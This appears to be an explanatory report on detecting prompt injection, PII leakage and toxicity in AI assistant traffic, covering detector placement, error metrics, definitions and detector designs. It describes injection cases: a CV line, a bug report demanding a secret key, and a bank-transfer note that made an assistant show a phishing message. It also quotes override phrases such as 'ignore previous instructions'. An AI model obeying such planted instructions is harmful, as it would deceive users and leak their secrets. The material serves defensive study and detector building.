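# Detecting prompt injection, personal data leakage and toxicity in AI assistant traffic

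## What is being scanned, and how does a detector decide?

A large language model is a program that takes in text and writes a continuation. An AI assistant combines a model with ordinary software that collects a user's question, passes it to the model and shows the answer. Banks, shops and software firms run assistants for customers and staff, and many of these assistants can also search company files, read email or operate other programs. An assistant's traffic is all the text that moves between the user, the model and these files, emails and programs.

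Organisations scan AI assistant traffic mainly for three things. Prompt injection is text that makes an assistant follow instructions from someone not entitled to give them. PII leakage occurs when personally identifiable information, such as a name with a bank account number, goes somewhere it should not. Toxicity is abusive, hateful, threatening or demeaning language. A detector is any rule, classifier or model that marks a piece of traffic as belonging to one of these categories. Vendors usually sell detectors as "guardrails", a looser word that also covers what the software does after a detection.

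### The path of one request

Suppose an employee of a furniture shop types, "Read this morning's complaint and draft a reply." Before the message reaches the model, the application puts the system prompt in front of it, which contains the developer's standing instructions about the assistant's role and limits, usually followed by the earlier turns of the conversation. The complaint is still in a mailbox, so the model writes a tool call, a structured request that the application carries out, and the application adds the customer's email to the model's input. (Some assistants fetch passages from a document store before the model runs, a step called retrieval.) The model may make several tool calls in a row, and some of them change things, by sending a message or editing a record. Finally, the model writes a response for the employee. The application copies much of this into a log.

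The model receives all of this text, including the customer's email and the developer's rules, as one stream. In *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, written for Britain's National Cyber Security Centre in December 2025, David C explains that language models enforce no boundary between instructions and data. They only predict the next token, a word or piece of a word, from the text so far. The application does have information about who supplied each piece of text, and a detector placed where it can access that information can use it.

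Microsoft offers four places to scan the traffic of agents (assistants that act through tools): the user's input, the tool call, the tool's response and the final output. NVIDIA's *Guardrail Types* adds a check on retrieved documents. A detector can also scan the log, but only to clean up after the exchange has happened.

| Inspection point | Text the detector reads | What it lacks |
|---|---|---|
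| User input | The user's message | Anything the assistant has yet to fetch |
| Retrieved documents and tool results | Emails, web pages, records | Often, the conversation that led to them |
| Tool call | The proposed action and the data it would send | The tool's answer |
| Response | The finished reply | Any chance to stop actions already taken |
| Log | Copies of the above | Any chance to prevent harm in the conversation itself |

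A detector on user input would correctly pass the furniture employee's message, even if the complaint contained a planted instruction. Matsuzaki staged a similar case in *Securing AI agents*, a post for the monitoring company Datadog. A user asked an agent to summarise a bug report, and the report contained an order to fetch a secret key and include it in the reply. The user's message was harmless and passed its check. Datadog's detector first flagged the attack when the report came back, then again at the tool call for the key and at the final answer. The example shows where in the path the evidence appears, but one staged attack on a vendor's own product doesn't measure how good the product is.

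A detector's decision also depends on how much context it receives with the text. In one managed service that Matsuzaki describes, the code that carries out a tool call receives only that call's parameters. A detector placed there could find a card number in an outgoing email, but could not check whether the user had asked to send an email. According to Google Cloud's *Model Armor overview*, the Model Armor scanning service inspects each prompt and response separately, with no memory of earlier turns. If a problem builds up over five messages, the service never scans those messages together.

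Developers also have to tell the detector who each piece of text came from. A system prompt is a list of commands, so an injection detector can flag it as an attack. Amazon's cloud business, AWS, therefore leaves the system prompt out of the check. AWS's *Detect prompt attacks with Amazon Bedrock Guardrails* warns that developers who call a model directly through certain interfaces must put tags around the user's part of the input, or the service does not filter for prompt attacks at all. *MAS-Guard* (2026), a research system, runs separate detectors for user messages and tool results. This seems sensible, because user messages are supposed to contain instructions and tool results such as bug reports are not.

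Delay is the main reason not to check everything at every stage. In Matsuzaki's demonstration, six checks took roughly 1.5 to 2.2 seconds each and added more than ten seconds to a single turn. *AgentDoG 1.5* (2026) avoids this by running one check just before the reply, covering the tool calls and results along with the draft answer. By then the tools have already run, so blocking the reply cannot undo actions such as sending an email.

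Streaming, where the answer appears on screen piece by piece, raises a similar problem. AWS's *Configure streaming response behavior to filter content* describes a mode that shows each piece immediately and scans it in the background. Users may then read objectionable text before the scan detects it, and the service cannot mask personal data in this mode.

David C recommends logging enough to spot an attack in progress, potentially the model's full input and output as well as its tool use. But *The Attack and Defense Landscape of Agentic AI* (Kim, Liu and colleagues, 2026) lists logging as one of the ways personal data leaks from agents. AWS's *Create your guardrail* warns that blocked content appears as plain text in invocation logs if the customer has turned them on. A card number that a detector blocks from reaching the model can therefore still be readable in the log.

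### Three categories in one product

Cloudflare, which runs network and security services for websites, attaches three results to the same request. Its *AI Security for Apps fields* lists a prompt injection score, the categories of PII in the prompt and the categories of unsafe topic. Google Cloud and Microsoft also bundle the three. Bundling makes engineering sense because the detectors read the same text at much the same points and each returns a label or a number, though the problems they detect have less in common.

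In prompt injection, an adversary writes the text. David C gives the example of a job applicant who hides a line in a CV telling the recruiter's assistant to approve it for interview. The line contains nothing offensive or private, and it would be an ordinary instruction if the recruiter had typed it, so a detector cannot identify the injection from the wording alone. David C is wary of filters that block known bad phrases, because an attacker has endless ways to rephrase. A detector's test score therefore measures how well it handles the attacks in the test, and may not predict how well it handles new ones.

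PII leakage often involves no adversary. In Google Cloud's example, a customer accidentally types a credit card number into a support chat. The shop would need that same number in a payment form, but it becomes a leak when it goes into the chat. Some leaks do begin with an attack, as in Matsuzaki's demonstration, where an injection was used to steal a secret. Even then, the injection detector looks for the planted instruction, while the PII detector looks for the data being sent out.

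Toxicity depends on a text's wording and its effect on the reader. Google Cloud defines harassment as "threatening, intimidating, bullying, or abusive comments targeting another individual". A detector can judge toxicity from the text alone better than it can judge a CV or a card number. But people disagree about which sentences fit the description, so what a detector counts as toxic depends on who wrote and applied the labelling policy.

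One overall "safety" rating for a bundled product therefore means very little. The product can be excellent at detecting card numbers and poor at detecting planted instructions, and an average of the two scores wouldn't show how well it does at either.

### From text to score to action

The simplest detector is a fixed pattern. Cloudflare's *PII detection* shows one for a company whose staff numbers are "EMP-" followed by six digits. The result is either a match or no match, with no score in between.

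Most detectors for looser categories learn from examples. Developers collect texts that people have labelled bad or harmless, and a training program adjusts the detector's internal numbers until the bad texts tend to score high and the harmless ones low. The detector then splits each new text into tokens and uses those numbers to calculate a score, often between 0 and 1. The score reflects how closely the text resembles the bad examples from training. A score of 0.9 does not by itself mean that nine in ten such texts are bad, although vendors often call the score confidence. Other products use a general-purpose language model to classify the text. The prompt injection check from Splunk, a software monitoring company, can work this way, and returns true or false with written reasoning.

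A detector flags a text when its score crosses a threshold that someone has set. Cloudflare's *Prompt injection detection* scores prompts from 1 to 99, with lower scores indicating greater danger. A rule that blocks everything under 20 stops the clearest attempts but may miss subtler ones, while a rule that blocks everything under 50 stops more attacks but also more innocent prompts. Google Cloud uses named levels instead. Its "High" setting flags only near-certain violations, while "Low and above" flags anything with even a slight sign of one. Administrators who switch products should check which way the scale runs, because "high" can easily mean the opposite of what they expect.

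Deciding what to do with flagged text is a separate step from detecting it. Microsoft reports two values for each check, "detected" and "filtered", and a prompt can be detected without being filtered. The usual choices are to block the text, redact part of it, warn the user or log the event. Redaction suits personal data because the message often still makes sense afterwards. AWS, for example, can replace a person's name with a tag such as [NAME-1]. For toxic replies, Palo Alto Networks' *Detect Toxic Content in LLM Requests and Responses* describes a service that can rewrite the output without the offending language. Cloudflare can also respond to a doubtful prompt with a challenge, which slows the sender down without refusing the prompt outright.

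One detector can trigger different actions depending on what it finds. Cloudflare suggests blocking card numbers and US social security numbers but only logging email addresses. It warns against blocking every type of PII because its categories include names, dates and places, which are common in ordinary conversation. Cloudflare and Google Cloud recommend a trial period in which the detector only logs. Staff review what it flagged, adjust the threshold, and turn on blocking once they trust the results.

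### Counting the errors

Staff who change a threshold need a way to tell whether the change helped. The table shows how a hypothetical detector performs at three thresholds on 1,000 messages that people have already labelled, 100 of them bad and 900 harmless. The detector scores each message from 0 to 1, with high scores meant for bad ones.

| Threshold | Bad messages flagged (of 100) | Harmless messages flagged (of 900) | Recall | False-positive rate | Precision | F1 |
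|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 95 | 180 | 95% | 20% | 35% | 0.51 |
| 0.5 | 80 | 45 | 80% | 5% | 64% | 0.71 |
| 0.8 | 60 | 9 | 60% | 1% | 87% | 0.71 |

Recall is the share of bad messages that the detector flags. In the middle row, it flags 80 out of 100, so 20 get through. The false-positive rate is the share of harmless messages that it flags by mistake, here 45 out of 900, or 5%. Precision is the share of flagged messages that are actually bad, here 80 out of 125, or 64%. Precision also depends on how common bad messages are. They make up a tenth of this set but usually far less of live traffic, which lowers precision even if the detector stays the same.

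In the table, a higher threshold cuts false alarms from 180 to 9 but raises misses from 5 to 40. No threshold can improve both, because the detector scores some harmless messages higher than some bad ones. Improving both requires a better detector. The choice of threshold depends on how much harm each kind of error does. Google Cloud, for instance, suggests that customers start with the "High" level for hate speech and harassment but with medium for prompt injection, accepting more false alarms where a miss could do more damage.

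F1 is the harmonic mean of precision and recall, or twice their product divided by their sum. It is useful for ranking detectors, but it can hide the balance between missed messages and false alarms, which an operator needs to know. Thresholds of 0.5 and 0.8 both give an F1 of 0.71, but at 0.5 the detector misses 20 bad messages and wrongly flags 45 innocent users, while at 0.8 it misses 40 and wrongly flags 9.

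AUC (area under the curve) measures how well the scores separate bad messages from harmless ones without fixing a threshold. The curve plots recall against the false-positive rate at every possible threshold. *Classification*, a lesson from Google's machine-learning course, explains the area as the probability that a random bad item scores higher than a random harmless one. With 100 bad and 900 harmless messages there are 90,000 such pairs, and the AUC is the share in which the bad message has the higher score. Guessing gives 0.5 and perfect ranking gives 1. Connecting the table's three points and the two corners of the graph with straight lines gives an area of about 0.94. Even with an AUC this high, the detector misses 40 bad messages in 100 when its operator accepts a false-positive rate of at most 1%.

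Accuracy, the share of all verdicts that are correct, is the least trustworthy measure. A detector that never flagged anything would score 90% on these 1,000 messages. Google gives a similar example in which 1% of items are bad, so a model that always answers "harmless" is 99% accurate but useless. Splunk reports "a 96% success rate" for its toxicity detector. If that figure means accuracy, a detector that flagged nothing would match it on any test set in which 4% of the texts were toxic.

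## What counts as a prompt injection?

Recall and precision are meaningful only after someone has labeled each message as bad or harmless, and people label prompt injections in different ways. The term has broadened since researchers began studying it in 2022, and vendors and dataset builders often apply it to attacks that have little in common.

### From hostile users to planted text

In *Ignore Previous Prompt*, Perez and Ribeiro (2022) found that a malicious user could override the developer's instruction in an application built on GPT-3, then the most widely deployed language model, with simple handwritten inputs. They studied two kinds of attack. Goal hijacking replaces the developer's task with the attacker's, such as making a translation tool write an advertisement. Prompt leaking makes the model reveal the developer's instruction.

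In both cases the attacker is the person typing. *Not what you've signed up for* (Greshake, Abdelnabi and colleagues, 2023) showed that the attacker can also be a third party. Once an assistant fetches web pages or reads email, anyone who can put text into those sources can get it to the model. One of the paper's targets was Bing Chat, a Microsoft assistant that could read whatever page the user had open in the browser. Instructions on the page affected the assistant even when the user could not see them, so a user who only asked for a summary could be the victim.

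The field still divides prompt injections into direct and indirect. In a direct injection, the person using the assistant writes the instruction. In an indirect injection, the instruction is in content the assistant reads, such as a web page, an email or a tool's output.

### A target task and an injected task

Early work consisted mostly of case studies, which made attacks hard to compare. *Formalizing and Benchmarking Prompt Injection Attacks and Defenses* (Liu, Jia and colleagues, 2023) gave a formal definition. It starts with the target task, the job the user wants done, which has an instruction $s^t$ and data $x^t$. The application joins them end to end (written $\oplus$) and sends them to the model $f$, which returns $f(s^t \oplus x^t)$.

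The attacker wants the model to do something else, the injected task, which has its own instruction $s^e$ and data $x^e$. An attack $A$ is any method of combining these with the original data to make compromised data:

$$\tilde{x} = A(x^t, s^e, x^e)$$

The application then sends $s^t \oplus \tilde{x}$ without detecting the change. The attack succeeds if the application accomplishes the injected task instead of the target task.

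Liu and colleagues' example is a planted line in a CV, much like David C's. A hiring manager asks the model whether the applicant has at least three years' experience with PyTorch, a programming library. This question is the target instruction, and the CV is the target data. The applicant has added a line to the CV that instructs the model to answer yes. A tester can't tell from a "yes" alone whether the attack worked, because a qualified applicant would get the same answer without the added line. The tester also has to know what the model would have answered without it.

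Liu and colleagues used this test to measure five attacks and ten defences across ten models and seven tasks. The definition assumes that the attacker can change the data but not the instruction. This suits a CV or a web page better than a chat window, where a user's message can be both the instruction and the attack.

The definition also depends on the outcome. If a well-trained model ignores the line in the CV, no injected task gets done, so strictly speaking there was no injection. An operator would still want to know about the line, since the next model might obey it. For detectors, Liu and colleagues drop the outcome and ask only whether the data contains an injected instruction or injected data. A benchmark of detectors therefore counts every attempt, including those that a benchmark of attacks would not count because they failed.

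### The industry's definition

Security teams are more likely to use the definition from OWASP (the Open Worldwide Application Security Project), a nonprofit whose risk lists often appear in audits and purchasing questionnaires. OWASP (2026) published its current Top 10 for LLM Applications on 3 August 2026, with prompt injection again in first place. Respan (2026), a vendor of testing and monitoring tools, and Infosecurity Magazine's *Prompt Injection Remains Biggest LLM Risk, Despite Limited Incidents* (2026) report the definition in the same words: an injection is input that "alters the model's behavior in ways the application developer did not intend".

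According to Respan, that input can be a user's text, a retrieved document, a tool's output, an image, a recording or something the assistant stored in memory earlier. OWASP calls an injection direct if it comes from the user or someone with the user's access, and indirect if it comes from outside content that the user neither wrote nor saw. The definition was once much narrower. According to SC Media, OWASP tied prompt injection closely to jailbreaks in 2023 and had separated direct and indirect forms more clearly by 2025.

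The current wording is very broad. Infosecurity Magazine mentions legitimate users as well as malicious actors, so an injection needs no attacker. Greshake and colleagues refer to incidents in which retrieved content accidentally made an assistant hostile. OWASP's definition seems to cover these incidents, but Liu and colleagues' definition does not, because nobody chose an injected task. Breadth is reasonable for a list of risks, since a developer should worry about accidents too. It works badly in a rule for labelling examples, because the labeller would need to know what the developer intended and how the model reacted, and usually has only the message.

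Loose boundaries also make incidents hard to count. OWASP's team classified 6,639 recorded incidents for the 2026 edition, and prompt injection would have dropped out of the top ten on that count alone. Practitioners' votes kept it first. The project leads think the number is low because companies defend hard against injection, so fewer successful attacks reach public databases. They may be right, but the count also depends partly on how the team classified incidents that fit more than one category. For example, an injection that leaks a customer record could also be recorded as a disclosure of sensitive information.

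### Jailbreaks, harmful requests and prompt extraction

Three other kinds of input often go under the name of prompt injection.

| Category | What the sender is after | Example at the furniture shop |
|---|---|---|
| Harmful request | Content the model should refuse to give anyone | A user asks outright how to build a weapon |
| Jailbreak | The same content, by getting around the refusal | The user wraps the request in a role-play |
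| System-prompt extraction | The developer's hidden instructions | A user gets the assistant to recite its rules on discounts |
| Prompt injection | Control of the assistant without the authority to direct it | A customer's email directs the assistant to change someone else's delivery address |

A useful way to tell an injection from a jailbreak is to ask whether anyone could properly have made the same request. A jailbreak usually seeks content that the developer trained the model to refuse to everyone, while an injection often seeks something that certain people are allowed to request, such as the delivery address changes that the shop's staff make every day. HiddenLayer, a security vendor, similarly describes jailbreaks as aiming at behaviour that is never acceptable, while an injection may trigger an ordinary action that does damage only in a particular application.

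*AI Safety Landscape for Large Language Models* (2024) instead distinguishes jailbreaks, which make a malicious prompt look benign, from injections, which make user input look like a system-level instruction. This describes many attacks well, but an injection can work without posing as a message from the system. It may only have to look like part of the document it appears in.

OWASP treats jailbreaking as a kind of direct prompt injection, and a jailbreak does alter the model's behaviour in a way the developer did not intend. The practical objection is that jailbreaks and other injections need different detectors. A jailbreak detector can look for forbidden content and attempts to get around a refusal, but an injected email requesting a change of address may contain neither.

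System-prompt extraction is a goal that an attacker can pursue by injection or simply by asking. Perez and Ribeiro (2022) counted it as one of two kinds of prompt injection. OWASP now lists it separately, and in 2026 widened the entry from "System Prompt Leakage" to "Hidden Context Exposure". Invicti's *OWASP LLM Top 10 2026* (2026) explains that the new entry also covers other material the user is not meant to see, such as tool descriptions and internal policy text. A detector that catches extraction attempts is therefore detecting prompt injection under the 2022 definition, but a separate risk under OWASP's current list.

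### What the datasets contain

These distinctions are often missing from the datasets used to train detectors. HiddenLayer reviewed public datasets that have "prompt injection" in their names or that developers use to train detectors for it. The one from the software company deepset has 662 entries, and its attacks are mostly attempts to provoke politically biased statements. Another, from the company Qualifire, has 5,000 entries and labels its malicious examples "jailbreak", though they include both injections and role-play jailbreaks. Two of the largest datasets come from hacking contests with narrow goals. Many of the 602,000 prompts in HackAPrompt are attempts to make a model print one fixed boast, and Mosscap has 280,000 prompts from another contest.

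HiddenLayer sells its own detection, so it has some interest in criticizing the free alternatives. But its complaint is easy to check against the datasets, and researchers outside the company describe similar mixing. Fomin (2026), in *When Benchmarks Lie*, assembled 18 datasets with about 105,000 examples and trained classifiers to label each example malicious or benign. The malicious label covers harmful requests, jailbreaks, injections and extraction attempts. That design is sensible for a general alarm, but the operator can't tell from a flag which of the four has happened.

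Products also combine the categories. *Beyond Pattern Matching* (Munirathinam, 2026) describes prompt-shield, an open-source injection detector whose list of attacker goals includes stealing the system prompt, using tools without permission and producing content the operator has forbidden. Munirathinam also tested the detector on AgentHarm, a benchmark that measures whether agents complete harmful tasks, and noted that this differs from measuring whether an injection succeeds.

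Two detectors sold for prompt injection may therefore have learned to flag quite different things. If one was trained mainly on deepset's examples, its training data included a lot of political provocation, while one trained on emails with planted instructions learned from attempts to take over an agent. Both could reach 95% recall on their own test sets, but the second would be much more useful to a bank. Buyers should ask to see the examples that a vendor counted as attacks.

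### The same words from someone else

Better labels would help, but they would not solve the harder problem in David C's CV example, which is that wording alone does not identify an injection. The sentence "Refund this order in full" is an instruction when the furniture shop's employee types it. When a customer writes it in a complaint, it is a request to the shop, which the assistant should pass on but not carry out. It is an attempted injection if the customer wrote it hoping that the assistant would issue the refund without being told to by the shop.

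Whether a sentence is an injection depends on its text, its source and the authority that source has over the assistant. Suppose a test set contains the same sentence 100 times as an employee's instruction and 100 times as an injection. A detector whose only input is the sentence must give all 200 copies the same score, so it flags all of them or none. Its recall and false-positive rate are either both 100% or both zero, and its AUC is 0.5. More training examples cannot change this, because the injections and the instructions have identical text.

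Real attacks are often easier to spot than this, which is why text classifiers work at all. Many attackers openly tell the model to disregard its instructions, something few employees would write. Munirathinam ran prompt-shield's fixed patterns on three outside benchmarks and found that they caught about 92% of attacks with explicit override wording, but only 35% to 45% of subtler indirect injections that lacked such wording. Fomin gives the example of a laptop's product description that includes a polite request to email the user's search history to an outside address, which is a request the user could also make.

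Developers who use a separate detector for tool results, like MAS-Guard's, can assume that the text it checks did not come from the user. It is less safe to assume that the user wrote everything in a user message. Greshake and colleagues describe an attack in which a malicious website adds instructions to text that a visitor copies, and the visitor then pastes both into ChatGPT.

Even a reliable record of where an instruction came from doesn't show whether the assistant should follow it. An employee may tell the assistant, "Do what the supplier asks in this email." The employee has then authorized the supplier's instructions, at least for ordinary business, and a detector that flagged every instruction in an email would block the work. That permission presumably doesn't cover sending the supplier the customer list. To judge that, a detector would need the employee's request, the email and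 some information about the shop's rules. Most classifiers receive far less. Fomin points out that Prompt Guard 2 and Llama Guard, two widely used detectors from Meta, accept only text and have no input for descriptions of an agent's tools, which matter in judging attacks on agents.

### The two-cent transfer

*How we helped Bunq secure their financial AI assistant* (Vissers and Van hamme, 2026), a report by the security vendor Blue41 on its own work, gives an example from a test of the assistant at bunq, a digital bank with more than 20 million customers. The tester sent €0.02 to a target account and wrote a note in the description field, as anyone making a transfer can. Nothing further happened until the account holder asked the assistant for recent transactions. The assistant then fetched the records, including the note, and passed them to the model as context.

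The model treated part of the note as an instruction. Its reply showed the account holder a phishing message disguised as a request from the bank to reconfirm their identity. Because the message appeared inside the bank's own app and could refer to real transactions, it would be far more convincing than a phishing email.

In Liu and colleagues' terms, the target instruction was to show the recent transactions, the target data was the list of records, and the injected task was to deliver the phishing message. The sender only had to be able to write in one field of the data, and needed no access to the victim's device or the bank's systems. The instruction counted as an injection because of its source. If bunq itself had told the assistant to ask a customer to log in again, that would have been a legitimate security step.

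Bunq had guardrails. Vissers and Van hamme write that a detector flagged a crude injection with high confidence, but that a more careful one was hard to tell from ordinary transaction data when read in isolation. This was a single controlled demonstration, so it doesn't show how often such notes get through. The account also comes from a vendor that sells security services and so has an interest in publicizing it. Still, the attack uses the mechanism that Greshake and colleagues demonstrated in 2023, which isn't specific to one bank.

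Blue41 discussed remedies with bunq including restricting the links the assistant could show, watching its replies for unusual behaviour, separating data from instructions more clearly, and keeping transaction descriptions away from the model unless a question required them. These remedies relied little on closer inspection of the note. If a customer asks only for a balance, for example, the assistant can answer without receiving a stranger's note, so no detector has to check it.

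## How are prompt injections detected?

If a bunq customer asks to see recent transactions, the assistant does need the strangers' notes, so a detector has to check them. Researchers and vendors have built six main kinds of detector, which differ mostly in how much information they use. A pattern rule uses only the characters of the text. The newest designs also use the assistant model's internal calculations and the instruction that the text is supposed to serve. Using this extra information usually takes more computing time or requires model access that an outside vendor doesn't have.

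A harmless question helps show what the text-based methods respond to. A student who types "What does the phrase 'ignore previous instructions' mean?" wants an explanation and is not trying to override any instructions.

### Keyword and pattern rules

Software can detect prompt injections by comparing each incoming text with a list of fixed patterns for known attack phrases. Developers usually write these patterns as regular expressions, a notation in which one line can match many similar strings. For example, one pattern might match "ignore", "disregard" or "forget" followed within a few words by "instructions" or "rules". In the open-source tools that Munirathinam reviews, each pattern has a severity label, and separate code combines the matches into a verdict.

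Pattern matching is fast, needs no training data or graphics chip, and shows staff exactly which pattern matched. But it also flags the student's question, because it matches the string "ignore previous instructions" regardless of the words around it. An exception for quoted phrases would fix this case, but attackers can use quotation marks too.

String matching also misses attacks that are paraphrased or written in another language, because the string it looks for is no longer there. Munirathinam's prompt-shield tries to catch these with local alignment, a technique biologists use to find similar stretches in two genetic sequences. It lines up the incoming text with known attack phrases and gives partial credit for words of similar meaning. This caught more attacks in one test, but it also raised the false-positive rate on harmless sentences with attack vocabulary from 0.9% to 3.8%. Other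 tools store past attacks and flag text with a similar meaning, but this doesn't help with an attack unlike any in the store.

Hand-built rules can also give reviewers a reason for each flag. In *Prompt Injection Detection is Regime-Dependent*, Akinrele and Gowda (2026) score a text separately for attempts to override the order of authority, imitate a system prompt, give the model a new role or evade filters. They found that these signals improved a trained classifier slightly in some settings, so the rules seem more useful as a supplement than as a replacement.

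### Encoder classifiers

An encoder classifier learns from labelled examples which texts to flag. Most of those built for prompt injection start from DeBERTa, a family of small language models from Microsoft that have already learned general patterns of language. Akhi (2026), in *Prompt Injection Detection using DeBERTa-v3*, describes how one such classifier works:

1. The tokenizer splits the text into tokens and puts a special token at the start.
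2. The encoder's layers turn every token into a vector, a list of numbers that depends on the other tokens around it.
3. The classifier takes the vector at the special token, $h$, as a summary of the whole text.
4. A final layer multiplies $h$ by learned weights $W$ and adds constants $b$, which gives one raw score for "benign" and one for "malicious".

The raw scores then become a probability:

$$(z_{\text{ben}}, z_{\text{mal}}) = Wh + b, \qquad p_{\text{mal}} = \frac{e^{z_{\text{mal}}}}{e^{z_{\text{ben}}} + e^{z_{\text{mal}}}}$$

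Akhi's classifier picks the label with the larger raw score, which is the same as setting a threshold of 0.5. Training adjusts $W$, $b$ and the numbers in every layer of the encoder.

Meta's Prompt Guard 2 comes in two sizes, 22 million and 86 million parameters (the adjustable numbers in a model). The larger one starts from a multilingual base model, and the smaller one is mainly for English. The model card for both, *Llama Prompt Guard 2 86M*, lists training data that includes harmless web text, ordinary user prompts, known attacks, synthetic injections and examples from attempts to break earlier versions. Meta also modified the tokenizer so that odd spacing and broken-up words are less likely to hide an attack.

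The card defines a malicious prompt narrowly, as one that explicitly tries to override earlier instructions, whether or not the request is harmful or likely to succeed. The first Prompt Guard had a separate label for text that might make a model follow instructions unintentionally, but Meta dropped it as too broad to be useful. So if Prompt Guard 2 doesn't flag the polite request in Fomin's laptop description, it is working as Meta trained it to.

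Meta also changed the training objective. Besides penalising wrong answers, it now penalises strongly negative "energy" on harmless examples. In the method that Meta adapted, energy is $-\log(e^{z_{\text{ben}}} + e^{z_{\text{mal}}})$, which becomes strongly negative when either raw score is very large. The penalty therefore discourages extreme confidence about the harmless texts in the training set, which might otherwise lead to errors on unfamiliar kinds of harmless text. Meta credits this change with a steep rise in recall at a 1% false-positive rate.

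Protect AI, a security company, trained its DeBERTa model on a mix of public datasets and injections based on research papers, security competitions and user feedback. The *Model Card for deberta-v3-base-prompt-injection-v2* states that the model covers only English and does not detect jailbreaks, and advises against using it to scan system prompts. The model's 184 million parameters include the table that turns tokens into vectors, while Meta's figure of 86 million for the larger Prompt Guard leaves that table out. Li and Liu (2024), in *InjecGuard*, counted the same number of arithmetic operations per check, about 60 billion, for Protect AI's model and the first Prompt Guard.

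Li and Liu also built their own classifier, now called PIGuard, and published its training data of 61,089 harmless texts and 15,666 injections. The public datasets contained few injections in formats such as CSV, so they had GPT-4o-mini, a small OpenAI model, write some in 17 formats. The resulting classifier caught more attacks but flagged more harmless sentences that contained words like "ignore".

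To fix this, Li and Liu gave the trained classifier every token in its vocabulary, one at a time. A single token can't be an attack, so if the classifier flagged one, it had learned to treat that token alone as evidence of an attack. They then had GPT-4o-mini write 1,000 harmless sentences, each containing up to three of the flagged tokens, and retrained the classifier from scratch with these sentences added to its training data.

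The vector $h$ depends on the whole sentence, so an encoder can in principle use "What does the phrase" and "mean" as signs that the student's question is harmless. Whether it does depends on the training examples. Meta's developer guide, *Llama Prompt Guard 2*, gives a score of 0.001 for "Hello, world!" and 1.000 for a message that orders the model to ignore its instructions and then asks for something unsafe. The student's question is as harmless as the greeting but shares words with the attack, so only running the model would show how it scores. When Li and Liu tested "Can I ignore this warning appeared in my code?", Protect AI's model put most of its weight on "ignore" and flagged the sentence, while PIGuard spread the weight more evenly and did not flag it. Akhi's dataset labels questions about the meaning of prompt injection as harmless to prevent this kind of error.

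Long documents need another step, because both sizes of Prompt Guard 2 accept at most 512 tokens, or about 400 English words. Meta recommends splitting longer texts into segments and scanning them in parallel. An operator would then normally flag the document if any segment crosses the threshold. A 5,000-token report has ten segments, and each is another chance for a false alarm. If each harmless segment had an independent 1% chance of a flag, the share of harmless reports flagged would be

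$$1 - 0.99^{10} \approx 9.6\%$$

Segments of the same document resemble each other, so the real share is probably lower, though still above 1%. A segment boundary can also cut an instruction in two. Overlapping the segments helps but requires more scans. The sample code on Protect AI's model card truncates the input at 512 tokens instead of splitting it, so a developer who copies the code unchanged never scans the rest of a long document.

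Encoders are fast and cheap to run. Meta reports that the larger model takes 92.4 milliseconds to process a full segment of 512 tokens on an A100, a data-centre graphics chip, and the smaller model takes 19.3. The hosting company Groq lists a price of $0.04 per million input tokens in *Prompt Guard 2 86M*, so one dollar pays for nearly 49,000 full segments.

### LLM judges

An LLM judge is a general-purpose language model prompted to act as a detector. The developer writes a definition of prompt injection, adds the suspect text and asks for a verdict, often with reasons. Software then reads the verdict from the reply. The developer needs no training data and can change the definition by editing the prompt.

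A developer can also give a judge context that Prompt Guard has no input for, such as the user's request, the tool's description and the shop's rules about customer lists. With this context, a judge could treat "Refund this order in full" differently depending on who wrote it, which the earlier methods could not do.

A judge responds to what a sentence means, so a capable model can recognise that the student is asking about the phrase and not giving an order. Weaker models are less dependable. *CourtGuard* (Wu and Maslowski, 2025) used three small models as judges and tested them on harmless sentences containing attack vocabulary. Google's Gemma judged only 58% of them harmless. Microsoft's Phi cleared 99% but missed most of the real attacks in another test. One of Gemma's assessments opened with "At first glance, this appears to be a straightforward, innocent question", which already points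 towards labelling the question an attack.

Wu and Maslowski tried to correct this by dividing the work among three models. One argues that the text is an injection, another argues that it is harmless, and a third reads both arguments and decides. This method raised fewer false alarms on average but missed more attacks, so the two extra model calls changed the balance of errors without improving the detector overall.

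The judge's prompt affects the result, and Fomin tested four versions with one model to see how much the accuracy varied. A judge also reads the attacker's text, so an injection can in principle hijack it too. Wu and Maslowski chose their models partly for their ability to resist such attacks.

The main practical objection is speed. Li and Liu timed several detectors in 2024:

| Detector | Kind | Time per check |
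|---|---|---|
| PIGuard | Encoder classifier | 15 ms |
| Protect AI's model | Encoder classifier | 16 ms |
| Lakera Guard | Commercial service | 710 ms |
| Llama-2-chat (7 billion parameters) | LLM judge | 3,111 ms |
| GPT-4o | LLM judge | 7,907 ms |

They also measured 15 milliseconds for the first Prompt Guard, while Meta reports 92.4 milliseconds, so timings from different tests are hard to compare. Models have become faster since 2024, but the gap between the two kinds of detector is still large. In 2025, Wu and Maslowski reported times of up to several seconds for local judges, compared with about 0.02 seconds for a small classifier.

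An operator can reduce the delay by sending only doubtful texts to the judge. If an encoder checks everything in 15 milliseconds and passes 2% of texts to a judge that takes 7.9 seconds, the average delay is about 0.17 seconds. The judge can then clear false alarms such as the student's question, but it never receives attacks that the encoder confidently scored as harmless. The operator can also run the judge alongside the assistant, which hides the delay but is safe only if the assistant can't change anything before the verdict arrives.

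### Known-answer detection

Known-answer detection checks whether untrusted text, such as an email or web page, hijacks a language model. The detector generates a random secret key and sends the model an instruction such as "Repeat [secret key] once while ignoring the following text:", followed by the untrusted text. The detector passes the text only if the reply contains the key, since a missing key presumably means that the model followed an instruction in the text instead.

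Let $g$ be the detection model, $s_d$ the check instruction, $k$ the key and $x$ the untrusted data. The rule, with $\oplus$ again meaning joined end to end, is:

$$\text{flag } x \text{ if } k \notin g(s_d \oplus x)$$

The detection model is separate from the assistant and needs no access to tools, so hijacking it does no damage.

An ordinary model makes mistakes in both directions, because it may resist a real injection or lose track of the key while reading a harmless page. Liu, Jia and colleagues (2025), in *DataSentinel*, therefore fine-tuned the detection model to be easier to hijack. (The two lead authors also wrote the 2023 definition of target and injected tasks.) The training objective is:

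$$\min_g \left[ -\,\text{mean}\;\ell\big(k, g(s_d \oplus x_c)\big) + \beta \;\text{mean}\;\ell\big(k, g(s_d \oplus x_t)\big) \right]$$

Here $\ell$ measures how far the reply is from the key, $x_c$ is data containing an injection, $x_t$ is clean data and $\beta$ sets the balance between the two terms. The first term trains the model to fail to return the key when there is an injection, and the second trains it to return the key when there isn't.

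Training is a game between a simulated attacker and the detection model. In each round, the attacker optimises the text that joins the injected task to the clean data, and the detection model then trains on the result. The attacker must get the detection model to return the key and also get a second model, which stands in for the assistant, to carry out the injected task. Without the second requirement, the attacker could succeed with injections too weak to affect an assistant.

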